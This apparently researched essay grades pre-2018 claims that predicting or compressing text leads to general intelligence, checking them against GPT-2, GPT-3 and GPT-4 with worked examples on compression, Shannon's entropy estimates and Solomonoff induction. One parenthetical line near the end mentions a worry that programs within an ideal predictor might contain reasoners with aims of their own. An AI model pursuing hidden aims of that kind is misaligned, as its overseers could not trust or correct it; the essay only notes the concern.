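# Which pre-2018 views on prediction as a path to general intelligence proved prescient

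## Prediction, compression and the models that serve as the test

A language model assigns probabilities to strings of text, usually by predicting each next piece from what came before. Long before language models could hold a conversation, some researchers believed that predicting or compressing text could lead to general intelligence, the ability to do many different intellectual tasks, including ones nobody had prepared the machine for. Others thought it could not. OpenAI, an AI company in San Francisco, announced the language models GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4 between 2019 and 2023, and both sides could check their positions against them.

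The models did not settle the argument, because people on several sides took them as vindication. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told Dwarkesh Patel in 2023 that predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) well means that you "understand the underlying reality that led to the creation of that ...". Researchers who had long worked on compression could point out that the whole industry was now doing it. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) observes that the standard way of training language models also trains them to compress as much as possible. In linguistics, Steven Piantadosi argued that modern language models "refute Chomsky's approach to language". Kodner, Payne and Heinz replied in *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century* (2023) that children become fluent on several orders of magnitude less language than these models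 are trained on, which was the mystery Noam Chomsky had originally pointed to. The dispute has continued, and *Language Models Model Language* (2025) dismisses the linguists' objections as products of theories that are themselves in doubt.

Much of this disagreement is between people addressing different questions. Sutskever's claim is about what good prediction requires, while the first point from Kodner and colleagues is about how much text a machine needs to achieve it. They could both be right, since a machine could understand everything Sutskever hopes it does and still need far more text than a child hears. Judging who was prescient requires separating such claims, and we need some terms to do that.

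### Code length, bits per character and perplexity

At each position in a text, a language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary (GPT-2's has 50,257), and these probabilities add up to one. The model's score depends on the probability p it gave to the token that actually came next. That token's code length is −log₂ p bits. A probability of 1/2 gives a code length of 1 bit, 1/8 gives 3 bits (since 8 = 2 × 2 × 2), 1/1024 gives 10 bits, and a probability of 1 gives 0 bits.

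Valmeekam, Narayanan and colleagues (2023) illustrate the idea in *LLMZip* with the sentence "My first attempt at writing a book". After the first four words, a model might rank "reading" first and "writing" second, with "driving" and "cooking" further down. Suppose it assigns a probability of 1/8 to "writing", then 1/2 to "a", then 1/4 to "book". The three words take 3, 1 and 2 bits to encode, for a total of 6. Multiplying the probabilities gives the same total, since 1/8 × 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/64 and −log₂(1/64) = 6.

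The average code length, here 2 bits per word, is the cross-entropy. Perplexity is two raised to that average, here 2² = 4, so the model's predictions were about as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely words. Bits per character is the same 6 bits divided by the 15 characters, including spaces, that "writing a book" adds to the sentence, which gives 0.4. Lower is better on all three measures.

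Bits per character allows a fair comparison of two models that split the same text into different tokens, because the number of characters is the same for both. Comparing their perplexities per token would be unfair, because the model with longer tokens makes fewer but harder guesses.

*Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019), the paper that introduced GPT-2, reported results on both scales. On the Penn Treebank, a standard test collection, GPT-2 had a perplexity of 35.76, against a previous record of 46.54. On text8, a stretch of cleaned-up Wikipedia, it needed 0.98 bits per character, against a previous record of 1.08. Such gains look bigger in perplexity than in bits. Perplexity on the Penn Treebank fell by 23 per cent, but code length fell by only about 7 per cent, from 5.54 to 5.16 bits per word. GPT-2 did worse than earlier systems on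 the One Billion Word Benchmark, where its perplexity was 42.16 and the previous record was 21.8. Radford and colleagues attributed this partly to the shuffling of the benchmark's sentences, which removes long-range context.

These scores also depend on whether the text was in the model's training data. Valmeekam and colleagues tested LLaMA-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), on a sample of text8. It got 0.71 bits per character, compared with 1.2 for the best earlier compressor they found in the literature. But text8 comes from Wikipedia, which LLaMA's training data seems to have included. So they also tested the model on a book that Project Gutenberg had released only in May 2023, and the score rose to 0.84. That is the safer estimate, though the score may have risen only because the book is harder to predict than an encyclopedia.

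### Why a good predictor is a good compressor

Arithmetic coding, a method from the 1970s, uses a list of probabilities to compress an entire message into a single number between 0 and 1.

A sender wants to transmit the message AIX, written in an alphabet of three letters (A, I and X), to a receiver who has the same model. The sender starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among the possible first letters in alphabetical order, giving each a share equal to its probability. The share of the actual first letter becomes the new interval, which the sender divides in the same way for the next letter. The probabilities below for the first two letters come from an example by Delétang and colleagues, while those for the third are invented to keep the arithmetic simple.

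| Letter sent | Model's probabilities for A, I, X | Interval afterwards | Code length |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.45, 0.30, 0.25 | 0 to 0.45 | 1.15 bits |
| I | 0.20, 0.60, 0.20 | 0.09 to 0.36 | 0.74 bits |
| X | 0.30, 0.20, 0.50 | 0.225 to 0.36 | 1.00 bits |

The last interval is 0.135 wide, which is the probability the model gave to the whole message (0.45 × 0.60 × 0.50). The sender must now identify a part of this interval in as few binary digits as possible. Each digit halves the remaining stretch of the line, with 0 picking the lower half and 1 the upper. The digits 0, 1, 0, 0 lead to the stretches 0 to 0.5, then 0.25 to 0.5, then 0.25 to 0.375, then 0.25 to 0.3125. The last stretch lies entirely inside the target interval, so the compressed message is 0100, four bits long. To decode it, the receiver takes the number 0.25 and repeats the same divisions. The number falls in A's share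 of the line, then in I's share of that, then in X's. A receiver who knows that the message has three letters can stop there.

A model that has learned nothing puts 1/3 on every letter. For the same message, its final interval is only 1/27 wide, and the shortest address inside it is 00110, which is five bits. The earlier model therefore saved one bit over just three letters. The coding procedure is the same for both, so the saving comes from better predictions. An interval stays wide when the model puts high probability on the letters that actually occur, and wide intervals have short addresses. With exact arithmetic, the method uses less than two bits more than the total code length, however long the message is. For a book, that rounding is negligible, and the compressed size depends almost entirely on the quality of the predictions.

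Training lowers a model's loss, which is the average code length per token of the training text. Arithmetic coding would produce a file of that size per token, so a model with a lower loss on a text compresses it into fewer bits, as *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) notes.

A compressor can also be used as a predictor. If adding a certain letter to the end of a text makes the compressed version three bits longer, that letter is assigned a probability of 1/8. Delétang and colleagues did this with gzip, a common file compressor, and had it continue a Wikipedia passage about the House of Lords. Gzip produced gibberish, while DeepMind's language model Chinchilla produced readable sentences about life peers. *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (2026) proves that, for arithmetic coding and similar schemes, one can construct a nearly accurate next-token model from near-optimal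 compression, and vice versa.

The receiver of a compressed file needs the model to decode it, so anyone measuring intelligence by file size must choose whether to count the model as well. Delétang and colleagues found that the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 compressed a gigabyte of Wikipedia to 8.9 per cent of its size. Adding the model's own 14 gigabytes makes the total about fourteen times as large as the original text. Which systems score best therefore depends on whether the model is counted.

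The larger gap is that the mathematics is not about intelligence. It shows that better prediction allows better compression. People before 2018 were arguing about a separate, empirical question, which was whether a machine that predicts or compresses well enough will also translate, reason or plan.

### GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4

*Better language models and their implications* (2019) announced GPT-2 on 14 February of that year. The model has 1.5 billion parameters and is a transformer, a network design from 2017 in which each position in a text can draw directly on all the earlier ones. OpenAI trained it only to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of web pages, which makes it a base model, a language model with no training except in predicting text. OpenAI left out links created after December 2017, so the training data ends when the period covered here does. OpenAI at first withheld the largest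 version for fear of misuse, then released it on 5 November 2019. The Next Web covered the release in *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release* (2019).

GPT-3 followed in May 2020. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) describes it as the GPT-2 method scaled up, with a bigger model, more varied text and longer training. It has 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2, and *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) puts its training text at 570 gigabytes. The tests departed from the earlier practice of retraining a language model on thousands of examples of each task. Brown and colleagues left the model's weights unchanged, wrote the task into its input as an instruction or as worked examples (typically 10 to 100), and let it predict what came next. They call this in-context learning. Since GPT-3 was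 also a base model, whatever it could do in those tests came from predicting text.

GPT-4, released in March 2023, is a less clear case. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company first trained the model to predict the next token and then used reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge a model's answers and further training rewards the kind they prefer. This second stage is a form of post-training, the general name for later training on instructions, human preferences or rewards for correct answers. OpenAI did not disclose the model's size or the make-up of its training data.

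GPT-4's abilities would be weak evidence about prediction if they came from post-training. OpenAI checked this by giving the model exam questions before and after post-training. Both versions did equally well on average on the multiple-choice questions, and OpenAI concluded that the ability seems to come mainly from pre-training. This is decent evidence, but OpenAI ran the test itself, and multiple choice is the format in which a base model is least hampered by not having learned to follow instructions.

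GPT-4 also accepts images. Most of its exam scores barely changed when OpenAI withheld the images, but the model could still have drawn on anything it learned from images in training. GPT-3 is therefore better evidence for claims about text alone.

The leading systems of 2026 are even further from pure prediction. Their developers train them heavily with reinforcement learning, much of it on problems with checkable answers, and build them to use tools such as search engines and to process images. Their achievements are therefore evidence of what developers can build on top of a text predictor, and only indirect evidence of what prediction does by itself.

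### Four questions and four grades

Most of the old positions combine several claims. For example, someone might have written that a machine that predicted text well enough would come to understand it, provided it had a camera and a built-in grammar. That writer would have been partly right but also wrong about a good deal, and a single verdict would hide one or the other. We therefore ask four questions about each position.

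- **Direction:** was it right about whether better prediction of text brings wider ability?
- **Data scale:** was it right about how much text the machine would need?
- **Modality:** was it right about whether text is enough, or whether the machine needs sight, touch or a body as well?
- **Mechanism:** was it right about how the thing would work inside, for instance by counting word sequences, by applying rules of grammar or by adjusting the weights of a neural network?

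A claim is right about direction if better prediction brought a wider range of abilities, even if GPT-4 is not generally intelligent.

There are four grades. A claim is *borne out* if the three models behaved as claimed and nothing up to 2026 has overturned it. It is *partly borne out* if it holds for only some of what it covered, or only under a condition that its author left out, and *not borne out* if the record contradicts it. Where an author took no position, the grade is *never claimed*, which counts neither for nor against the author. Some of the best-known work in this area consists of theorems about ideal predictors that no computer could run. Whether a theorem is true depends on its proof, not on how the models behaved, so the grade applies only to what its author said would follow for real machines.

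A claim counts only in the form in which its author published it, because people tend to remember successful ideas as better than they were. It must also have been published before 2018. Radford and colleagues speculated in 2019 that a large enough language model would begin to learn the tasks demonstrated in its training text in order to predict that text better. This is very nearly the claim at issue, but it doesn't count as foresight because they published it after the cutoff, alongside the results that supported it.

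The same rule applies to the sceptics. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026) describes a recurring argument that, because Chomsky showed in 1957 that the surface statistics of word strings cannot capture grammar, language models trained on such statistics cannot capture it either. The paper objects that the early failures were those of simple Markov models, which predict the next word from the few words before it. It compares holding those failures against today's systems to citing the Wright brothers' first flights as proof that jets cannot cross the Atlantic. Chomsky's own claim has to be judged on what he wrote, and if the paper is right, the mistake lies with those who later applied his argument to a kind of machine that did not exist in 1957.

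## Shannon and the statistical language modellers

For most of the twentieth century, the people who worked hardest on predicting text did so to study language or build practical tools, not to make a machine think. In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), Claude Shannon used prediction to estimate the entropy of English. Later engineers at IBM, Microsoft and elsewhere used it to build speech recognisers and translation systems. Most of them took no position on general intelligence, so their grade on that question is *never claimed*. But they did forecast how much better prediction could get and what the improvement would take, and enough time has passed to check those forecasts.

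### Shannon's guessing game

Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Labs, wanted to know the entropy of English, which is the smallest average number of bits per letter into which anyone could compress it. A perfect predictor would achieve exactly this code length. He began with counts of letters and words, and treated the space as a twenty-seventh letter. The more a predictor had to go by, the fewer bits it needed:

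| What the predictor goes by | Bits per character |
|---|---|
| Nothing (27 equally likely characters) | 4.76 |
| How common each letter is | 4.03 |
| The letter before | 3.32 |
| The two letters before | 3.1 |
| How common each whole word is | 2.14 |

Published tables of letter sequences stopped at three letters, so Shannon used people to study longer sequences, reasoning that anyone who speaks a language has "an enormous knowledge of the statistics of the language" without being aware of it. A subject guessed an unfamiliar passage one letter at a time, with all the text so far in view. After each wrong guess, the experimenter supplied the right letter. In one passage, the subject guessed 89 of 129 characters correctly. Most errors came at the beginnings of words and syllables, where more continuations were possible. In "oblong", for example, he missed the O, the B and the L, then got the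 remaining three letters.

The passage can then be rewritten with a dash for every character the subject guessed correctly and the actual letter for every one he missed. Shannon argued that this version contains all the information in the original. He imagined giving it to the subject's identical twin, who would make exactly the same guesses in the same situation. The twin guesses the passage from the start, knowing that his guess is right wherever there is a dash and reading the letter wherever one is given. He therefore has the same preceding text at each step as his brother had, and can recover the whole passage. The twins correspond to the sender and receiver in arithmetic coding, with a human brain as their shared model.

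Since no such twin exists, Shannon replaced him with a table. He wrote that good prediction requires only the preceding N letters, "with N fairly small". One could therefore ask the subject in advance for his guess after every possible run of N letters, and give both ends of the line a copy of the answers. The table would have about 200 trillion rows for N = 10, and for N = 100 the number of rows would have 144 digits. It works as a thought experiment, but a machine that predicts from long passages has to work in some other way.

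In a second version of the game, the subject kept guessing until he found the right letter, and Shannon recorded how many guesses each letter took. In a sentence about a motorcycle, 79 of the 102 characters took a single guess and only eight took more than five. He then used samples from a biography of Thomas Jefferson to see how much the preceding text helped. The first guess was right 36 times in 100 when the subject knew the two preceding letters, 51 times when he knew four, and 80 times when he knew about 100.

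These counts don't give the entropy directly, because a guess shows which letter the subject thinks is most likely but not how likely he thinks it is. Suppose half the characters in a text take one guess, a quarter take two, an eighth take three and an eighth take four. The list of guess numbers carries the same information as the text, by the twin argument. Encoding those numbers by their frequencies takes 1, 2, 3 and 3 bits respectively, an average of 1.75 bits per character, so the entropy cannot be higher than that.

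The entropy could be lower, though, because the same counts would arise if a quarter of the characters were certain, a quarter had two equally likely options, and half had four. Those three groups have entropies of 0, 1 and 2 bits per character, for an overall average of 1.25. Shannon proved that, if the guesser is ideal, no text with these counts can have a lower entropy. The entropy is therefore between 1.25 and 1.75 bits per character.

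When this reasoning was applied to the real counts for about 100 known letters, it gave a lower bound of 0.6 bits per character and an upper bound of 1.3. Shannon warned of sampling error. He also acknowledged that he had proved the lower bound only for an ideal predictor, while his data came from people, but he thought from rough calculations that this difference did not matter much.

Thomas Cover and Roger King improved Shannon's method in 1978 by having people bet on the next letter. A bet shows how confident someone is, which allows tighter bounds on the entropy of English. A language model is an even better subject, because it assigns a probability to every possible next token.

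### How far back a predictor has to look

Shannon's "fairly small" N is somewhat at odds with his remarks on redundancy in the same paper. He estimated that English is roughly 75 per cent redundant, meaning that its structure determines much of what comes next. He added that the figure might be higher if it included structure extending over paragraphs and chapters, though he thought measurements over such lengths would be more erratic and depend more on the type of text.

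In *Large language models and the entropy of English*, Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2026) tested both remarks by having four language models play the guessing game. With 100 characters of context, the models' code lengths on web pages fell within Shannon's bounds, which is impressive for an experiment he ran by hand and published in 1951. But the code lengths kept falling slowly as the context grew to about 10,000 characters, or several pages. Beyond 1,000 characters, three of the four models agreed almost perfectly, and none showed signs of levelling off. Scheibner and colleagues think any floor lies below half a bit per character.

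Scheibner and colleagues also checked whether this pattern comes from English rather than from the models. Without using a model, they counted which characters in the text occur together at a given distance. In the web pages, one character still carried a little information about another thousands of characters away. This doesn't mean that the two influence each other directly. A long passage might help a predictor because distant words bear on the next one, or only because it gives a better idea of the topic.

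For poetry, by contrast, code lengths were higher and seemed to reach a plateau. Scheibner and colleagues could not tell whether the difference between genres comes from the texts themselves or from the models' training data, but Shannon's warning about the type of text looks sound in either case.

So the remark about a fairly small N is *not borne out*, at least if it means that a predictor gains nothing from looking back more than about a hundred letters, while the hedge about paragraphs and chapters is *borne out*. But Shannon needed the first remark only to remove the need for the twin, and the gains from very long context are modest. When Scheibner and colleagues trained their own small model, it learned short-range structure quickly and long-range structure much more gradually.

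### IBM replaces the people

People guess letters slowly, so for forty years estimates of the entropy of English came from samples of a few hundred letters at most. Brown, Della Pietra and colleagues (1992), in *An Estimate of an Upper Bound for the Entropy of English*, replaced the human subjects with a computer. (This is Peter Brown of IBM, not the lead author of the GPT-3 paper.) They used an n-gram model, which predicts the next word from counts of the few words just before it, in this case the previous two (a trigram model). If "States" usually follows "the United" in the training text, the model gives "States" a high probability after that pair.

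The IBM group collected its counts from 583 million words, including newswire stories, proceedings of the Canadian parliament, legal depositions, office mail and Sherlock Holmes. It tested the model on the Brown Corpus, about a million words of prose from 1961. The model needed 1.75 bits per character, including capitals and punctuation, while a standard Unix compression program needed 4.43. The group insisted that a model must have no knowledge of the test text, a rule that also casts doubt on LLaMA's score on Wikipedia. They thought people could probably still predict English better than their model.

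Their interest was practical. A speech recogniser may pick up sounds that fit both "a tale of two cities" and "a tail of two cities". The language model gives the first a much higher probability, so the recogniser chooses it. Brown and colleagues wrote that lower cross-entropy leads directly to better performance in speech recognition, machine translation, handwriting recognition and spelling correction. This was the nearest the group came to a claim about where better prediction would lead. For those tasks it is *borne out*, although later researchers found the link less direct. The group did not claim that better prediction would bring general ability. Each application had its own system, with the language model as one component, and they did not suggest that the model might translate by itself.

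The conclusion of the IBM paper is more ambitious than the rest. Brown and colleagues presented their result as a gauntlet thrown down to computational linguists. They proposed the Brown Corpus as a standard test and hoped that competition on it would "gradually corral the wild and unruly thing" that is English. They had three sources of improvement in mind:

- **More text.** A larger training collection would give more reliable counts.
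- **Models that adapt.** A model could use the early part of a document to predict the later part.
- **Linguistics.** The trigram idea "seems almost moronic", they wrote, because it takes no notice of meaning, discourse or most of grammar. Surely the extensive research on those subjects could help.

The hope for steadily falling scores is *borne out*. GPT-2 later reached 0.98 bits per character and LLaMA 0.84, though on different texts, so the comparison is rough. The forecasts about more text and about adaptation are also *borne out*. Transformers adapt their predictions to the earlier part of a document, as forecast. The forecast about linguistics is *not borne out*. OpenAI trained GPT-2 and GPT-3 on plain text without supplying any grammar, so whatever the models learned about language came from that text.

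*A Pendulum Swung Too Far* (Church, 2011) gives some idea why people who worked on predicting English every day did not ask whether a perfect predictor would be intelligent. Kenneth Church helped bring statistical methods back into the study of language around 1990, during a funding slump that followed years of inflated promises about artificial intelligence. In 1960, for instance, Herbert Simon had expected machines to be able to replace people in every job in an organisation in much less than twenty-five years. Church's generation reacted by choosing problems it could solve, such as labelling words as nouns or verbs. He calls this picking low-hanging fruit, and says that all they wanted was "a seat at the table". A claim that prediction leads to general intelligence would have sounded like the old promises.

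### Rosenfeld and the missing knowledge

The trigram was still the standard model in 2000, when Rosenfeld judged in *Two Decades of Statistical Language Modeling* that existing models would soon gain little from additional text. He found it ironic that the most successful models used so little knowledge of what language is. An n-gram model would work the same way on a string of arbitrary symbols with no thought behind them. He quoted Fred Jelinek, whom he described as the leading proponent of the statistical approach, as saying that the field must "put language back into language modeling".

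Rosenfeld had evidence that the models lacked knowledge. Researchers at IBM and elsewhere had repeated Shannon's experiment to find out what their models were missing, and had found that people could easily improve on a model's predictions, apparently by reasoning about the language, the subject matter and everyday life. This is close to Sutskever's 2023 argument that a machine has to understand a good deal to predict well. But Sutskever inferred that training a machine to predict would make it understand, while Rosenfeld inferred that people would have to put the understanding in.

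He proposed two ways to do so. One was to let a person correct the program's decisions. A program that sorts words into classes might fail to put "Tuesday" with the other weekdays because it had rarely seen the word, and a person could overrule it. The other was to encode expert knowledge as a prior, a starting assumption that enough data can revise. An expert would specify that the weekdays behave alike, and the model would learn to treat Friday differently if the training text contained enough instances of "Thank God It's Friday".

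Rosenfeld is *partly borne out*. He was right that n-gram counts were reaching their limits and that better prediction would draw on knowledge of the language and the world. He was wrong about the source of that knowledge, which the GPT models got from their training text rather than from experts. He also deserves some credit for seeing promise in methods that would place related words near one another. He pointed out that, to an n-gram model, BANK is no closer to LOAN than it is to BRAZIL. Neural language models do place related words near one another, and they learn the placement during training.

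His survey also shows why hardly anyone expected one general-purpose model. Language models did much worse on text unlike their training data. Rosenfeld reported that 2 million words of casual telephone conversations were far more useful for modelling such conversations than 140 million words of broadcast news. Even a model trained on Dow Jones newswire had twice the perplexity when tested on very similar Associated Press stories. That experience made it sensible to collect the right text for each task. Rosenfeld was more hopeful, because he blamed crude methods for carrying knowledge from one kind of text to another. He seems to have been right, since GPT-2, trained on all sorts of web pages, later set a record on the Penn Treebank.

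### Goodman abandons hope

The gloomiest forecast came from Goodman (2001), whose *A Bit of Progress in Language Modeling* combined nearly every known improvement to the trigram into one enormous model. On 284 million words of business news, the model cut perplexity by 41 per cent relative to a good trigram model. But in a speech recogniser it reduced the number of wrong words by only 8.9 per cent, and it was far too big and slow for any product.

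Joshua Goodman of Microsoft Research concluded, under the heading "All hope abandon, ye who enter here", that meaningful, practical reductions in recognition errors were hopeless. He argued that every technique that beat the trigram needed too much memory or computing time to be worth using, and that the gains looked much smaller when measured in bits than in perplexity. He added that researchers tended to compare their inventions with a weak version of the trigram, which created an illusion of progress. In a marginal note, Goodman calls this part of the paper a cynical diatribe, and in a footnote elsewhere he admits to being "pessimistic about almost everything". Some of this is probably humour, but the arguments are serious.

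One of Goodman's measurements seemed to support Shannon's remark about a fairly small N. He tried n-gram models of up to 20 words and found no improvement beyond seven. In hindsight, this limit came from relying on counts, because long sequences of words hardly ever recur. Rosenfeld had noted that even after 38 million words of newspaper articles, a third of the three-word sequences in new articles from the same source had never occurred before. A model that can treat similar passages alike doesn't need exact repeats, which is how the language models in the study by Scheibner and colleagues could benefit from thousands of characters of context.

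Goodman's forecast is *not borne out*. In 2017, researchers at Saarland University compared a 5-gram model with neural networks on the same newspaper text. The 5-gram model had a perplexity of 73.7 and the best neural network had 33.6, a reduction of about 18 per cent even in bits, the measure Goodman considered more honest. By then some speech recognisers reportedly made hardly more errors than people, though this was partly due to better handling of the sound. His pessimism was more accurate about the particular techniques he had tested.

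The same paper contains two better forecasts. Goodman looked at an early neural language model by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, and found that the best n-gram model he could build from the same information beat it by a "meaningless 2%". Since the network was simple and had plenty of room for improvement, he called it a very promising area of research. He also advised his colleagues to spend less effort on improving language models and more on finding new uses for them, because almost any machine learning problem could be a language modelling problem. Both claims were borne out. The second is close to what GPT-3 later demonstrated when people gave it new tasks by writing them into its input. But Goodman was recommending a technique that people could apply to one problem after another, and did not suggest that a single model might handle them all.

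### Church's pendulum

A decade later, Church worried that his own side had won too completely. He saw computational linguistics as swinging between empiricists, such as Shannon in the 1950s and the IBM group around 1990, who learned from data, and rationalists, such as Noam Chomsky and Marvin Minsky in the 1970s, who began from theories of language and mind. The swing seemed to take about twenty years, so his timeline ended with "2010s: A Return to Rationalism?"

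The question mark was justified. A reviewer had pointed out that a twenty-year rhythm would put a peak of rationalism in the 1930s, when both schools were prominent, and Church conceded in a caption that he had drawn the oscillation "to make a point". He had a better argument that didn't depend on the rhythm. Short n-grams capture the easy facts about language, such as which words tend to appear next to each other. Once researchers had exploited those facts, they would have to deal with relations between words far apart in a sentence, which Chomsky had always said n-grams could not handle. Church expected machine translation to make more and more use of "richer and richer linguistic representations".

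Church's forecast was *partly borne out*. He was right that progress would require going beyond n-grams and dealing with long-distance relations, but the return to rationalism did not happen. By 2017, purely neural translation systems were matching established ones in some settings, and the GPT models that followed were more empiricist than anything IBM had built. In *The Case for Empiricism (With and Without Statistics)*, Church (2014) restated his forecast as a bet that the dominant trend would change. That version is easier to defend, since neural networks did displace the count-based methods, but it gives very little indication of where the field was going.

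### Ten to twenty more years

The last forecast of the period came from Shen, Oualil and colleagues at Saarland, who asked in *Estimation of gap between current language models and human performance* (2017) how much more research language models would need. Progress had suddenly sped up. They reported that the year before, in *Exploring the Limits of Language Modeling*, Rafal Jozefowicz and colleagues had lowered the record perplexity on a standard test from 51 to 30 by training on more text with modern graphics processors. Nobody knew whether this improvement covered most of the distance to a perfect model or a small part of it.

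Shen and colleagues tested various language models on 400 newspaper sentences. They gave each model the first eight words of a sentence and had it finish the sentence by always choosing the most probable next word. After "Wednesday was the first day at school for", the trigram model repeated "the first time in" without end. Then 288 people rated the sentences, with the human originals mixed in, on a scale from "clearly unhuman" to "clearly human". A model's score was the number of its sentences rated clearly human divided by the number rated clearly unhuman. The best model was an LSTM, a neural network that carries a memory from word to word.

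| Writer of the sentence endings | Perplexity | Human judgement score |
|---|---|---|
| Trigram model | 112.2 | 0.16 |
| 5-gram model | 73.7 | 0.60 |
| Simpler recurrent network | 45.7 | 2.08 |
| Best LSTM | 33.6 | 3.51 |
| Human journalists | 12 (estimated) | 7.95 |

Models with lower perplexity generally produced more convincing sentences. Shen and colleagues fitted a curve to the results for all their models and extended it to the journalists' score of 7.95, which it reached at a perplexity of 12. They concluded from the years in which each type of model first came into use that human performance was about 10 to 20 years of research away, or between 2027 and 2037.

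The estimate of 12 rests on a long extrapolation. The models they tested ranged from 8.2 bits per word down to 5.1, and the curve had to continue to 3.6, a further distance almost half the range tested. The curve was cubic, and a cubic can bend sharply beyond its data. The data were also least orderly at the low-perplexity end, where the extrapolation began. One LSTM with a perplexity of 35.9 scored only 1.54, while another with a worse perplexity of 39.8 scored 2.91.

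Shen and colleagues saw support for their findings in Shannon's results, which they converted into a human perplexity of 11.8 per word. But that figure comes from his lower bound. His upper bound of 1.3 bits per character converts to a perplexity of about 142. The range from 12 to 142 covers most of the models in the experiment, so the agreement with Shannon is very weak evidence for their findings.

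In 2020 Steve Omohundro compared the figure of 12 with GPT-3's perplexity of 20.5, which made people look much better than the model at prediction. Shlegeris and colleagues (2022), in *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction*, objected that the two figures came from different collections of text and that the extrapolation made the human one unreliable. The figure of 12 was also supposed to be the perplexity of a model whose sentences would pass for human. It doesn't measure how well people predict, since someone can write an excellent sentence without being good at guessing the next word of somebody else's. When Shlegeris and colleagues tested people directly, the people did worse than a version of GPT-2.

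The claim that better prediction brings more humanlike text is *borne out*. The timetable is *not borne out*, because it was too slow. If human performance means guessing the next token, a language model had reached it by 2019, two years into a forecast of ten to twenty. There is less direct evidence on whether a model could pass for human when finishing a newspaper sentence, which is a different test. But GPT-4 was taking professional exams six years after the forecast, and it would probably have had little trouble completing a sentence about the first day of school.

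## Solomonoff induction and universal prediction

Decades before engineers at IBM and Microsoft tried to predict English slightly better than previous models had, Ray Solomonoff asked what the best possible predictor would be for any sequence of symbols. He worked at the Zator Company, a small, mainly military-funded research firm in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and he wanted a machine that could learn. According to the obituary *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009*, his early report "An Inductive Inference Machine" stressed training sequences and using old solutions to solve harder problems.

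Solomonoff (1964), in *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I*, treated learning from experience as continuing one very long string of symbols. The string could contain a weather record, a list of sums with their answers or a shelf of books, so a machine that continues it correctly makes a forecast, does a sum or writes the next sentence.

### The weighted sum over programs

Solomonoff's predictor starts from a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. Each program is a string of 0s and 1s. Suppose someone writes a program by tossing a coin for every bit. A particular 10-bit program then comes up with probability 1/1024, and a particular program of ℓ bits with probability 2^(−ℓ). The prior probability of a string x is the chance that a program written this way prints something beginning with x:

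M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)), summed over every program p whose output begins with x

The predictor sets the probability that a comes after x to M(xa)/M(x). This is the fraction of the total weight of programs whose output begins with x that belongs to those printing a next.

Suppose that only two programs print the string 010101. The first is 10 bits long and repeats 01 forever. The second is 16 bits long and prints the six digits from a stored copy, then prints 1s. Their weights are 1/1024 and 1/65,536, so the first outweighs the second by 64 to 1. The first program prints a 0 next and the second prints a 1, so the predictor gives 0 a probability of 64/65, or about 98.5 per cent.

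If the next digit is a 1, the repeating program is eliminated and the literal program gets all the weight. If the pattern continues to 01010101, the literal program is eliminated instead. A new literal program could spell out all eight digits, but it would need about 18 bits, and the odds against it would be 256 to 1. The real sum includes infinitely many programs, but the weight shifts in the same way. As more digits arrive, short rules that fit the data gain weight relative to programs that merely list it.

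Program lengths depend on the programming language. In a language with no convenient way to write a loop, "repeat 01" might take 20 bits, and the literal program would be shorter. The invariance theorem limits this effect. A translator between two languages has a fixed length, so switching languages never adds more than that length to the shortest program for any string. The choice of language has little effect on predictions over a long sequence, but it can determine the prediction after six digits.

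### Why the errors add up to a finite total

Suppose a program N bits long generates the sequence, and the predictor always guesses the more probable digit. Each wrong guess eliminates programs holding at least half of the remaining weight. The total weight starts at no more than 1, so at most 2^(−k) is left after k mistakes. The true program is never eliminated, and its weight is 2^(−N), so the predictor makes at most N mistakes, however long the sequence runs. For the "repeat 01" program, the limit is ten mistakes.

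Many sources are partly random, so even an ideal predictor will often guess wrong. The convergence theorem covers these by comparing the predictor's probabilities with the true ones. Let μ be the true source, and let K(μ) be its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that describes it. Since that program is part of the sum, M(x) is at least 2^(−K(μ)) times the probability that μ gives to x. In terms of code length, the predictor needs at most K(μ) more bits than someone who knew the source, for the entire sequence. A standard inequality turns extra bits into squared error. For sequences of 0s and 1s, the result is

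expected total of (predicted probability of a 1 − true probability of a 1)² ≤ ½ × ln 2 × K(μ)

apart from a constant that depends on the computer. For a source of 1,000 bits, the right-hand side is about 347. An error of 0.1 in the probability adds 0.01 to the total, so the predictor can be off by that much only about 35,000 times on average, even in a sequence that never ends. The theorem does not show when those errors will occur.

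None of this was proved in 1964. Solomonoff acknowledges in his abstract that "few rigorous results are presented", and Hutter (2000), in *Error Bounds for Universal Solomonoff Sequence Prediction*, dates the bound to 1978.

### Hutter adds actions and rewards

Solomonoff's predictor has no goals. In *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, Marcus Hutter combined it with decision theory to define an agent, now known as AIXI. At each step, the agent considers every program that could be generating its surroundings, given its past actions, observations and rewards. It gives shorter programs more weight, as before, and chooses the action with the highest expected total future reward.

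Acting on a prediction is different from making one. Suppose the agent has seen 010101 and must bet on the next digit. A correct bet on 0 earns 1 point, and a correct bet on 1 earns 100. With the two programs above, a bet on 0 earns 0.98 points on average and a bet on 1 earns 1.54, so the agent bets on 1 even though it expects a 0.

Hutter argued that this agent is the most intelligent unbiased agent possible. In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) he called it a mathematical "solution" of the AI problem, but also "more a theory or formal definition rather than an algorithm". (Paul Christiano later raised a different worry, that some of the short programs might contain reasoners with aims of their own.)

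### Why no computer can run either one

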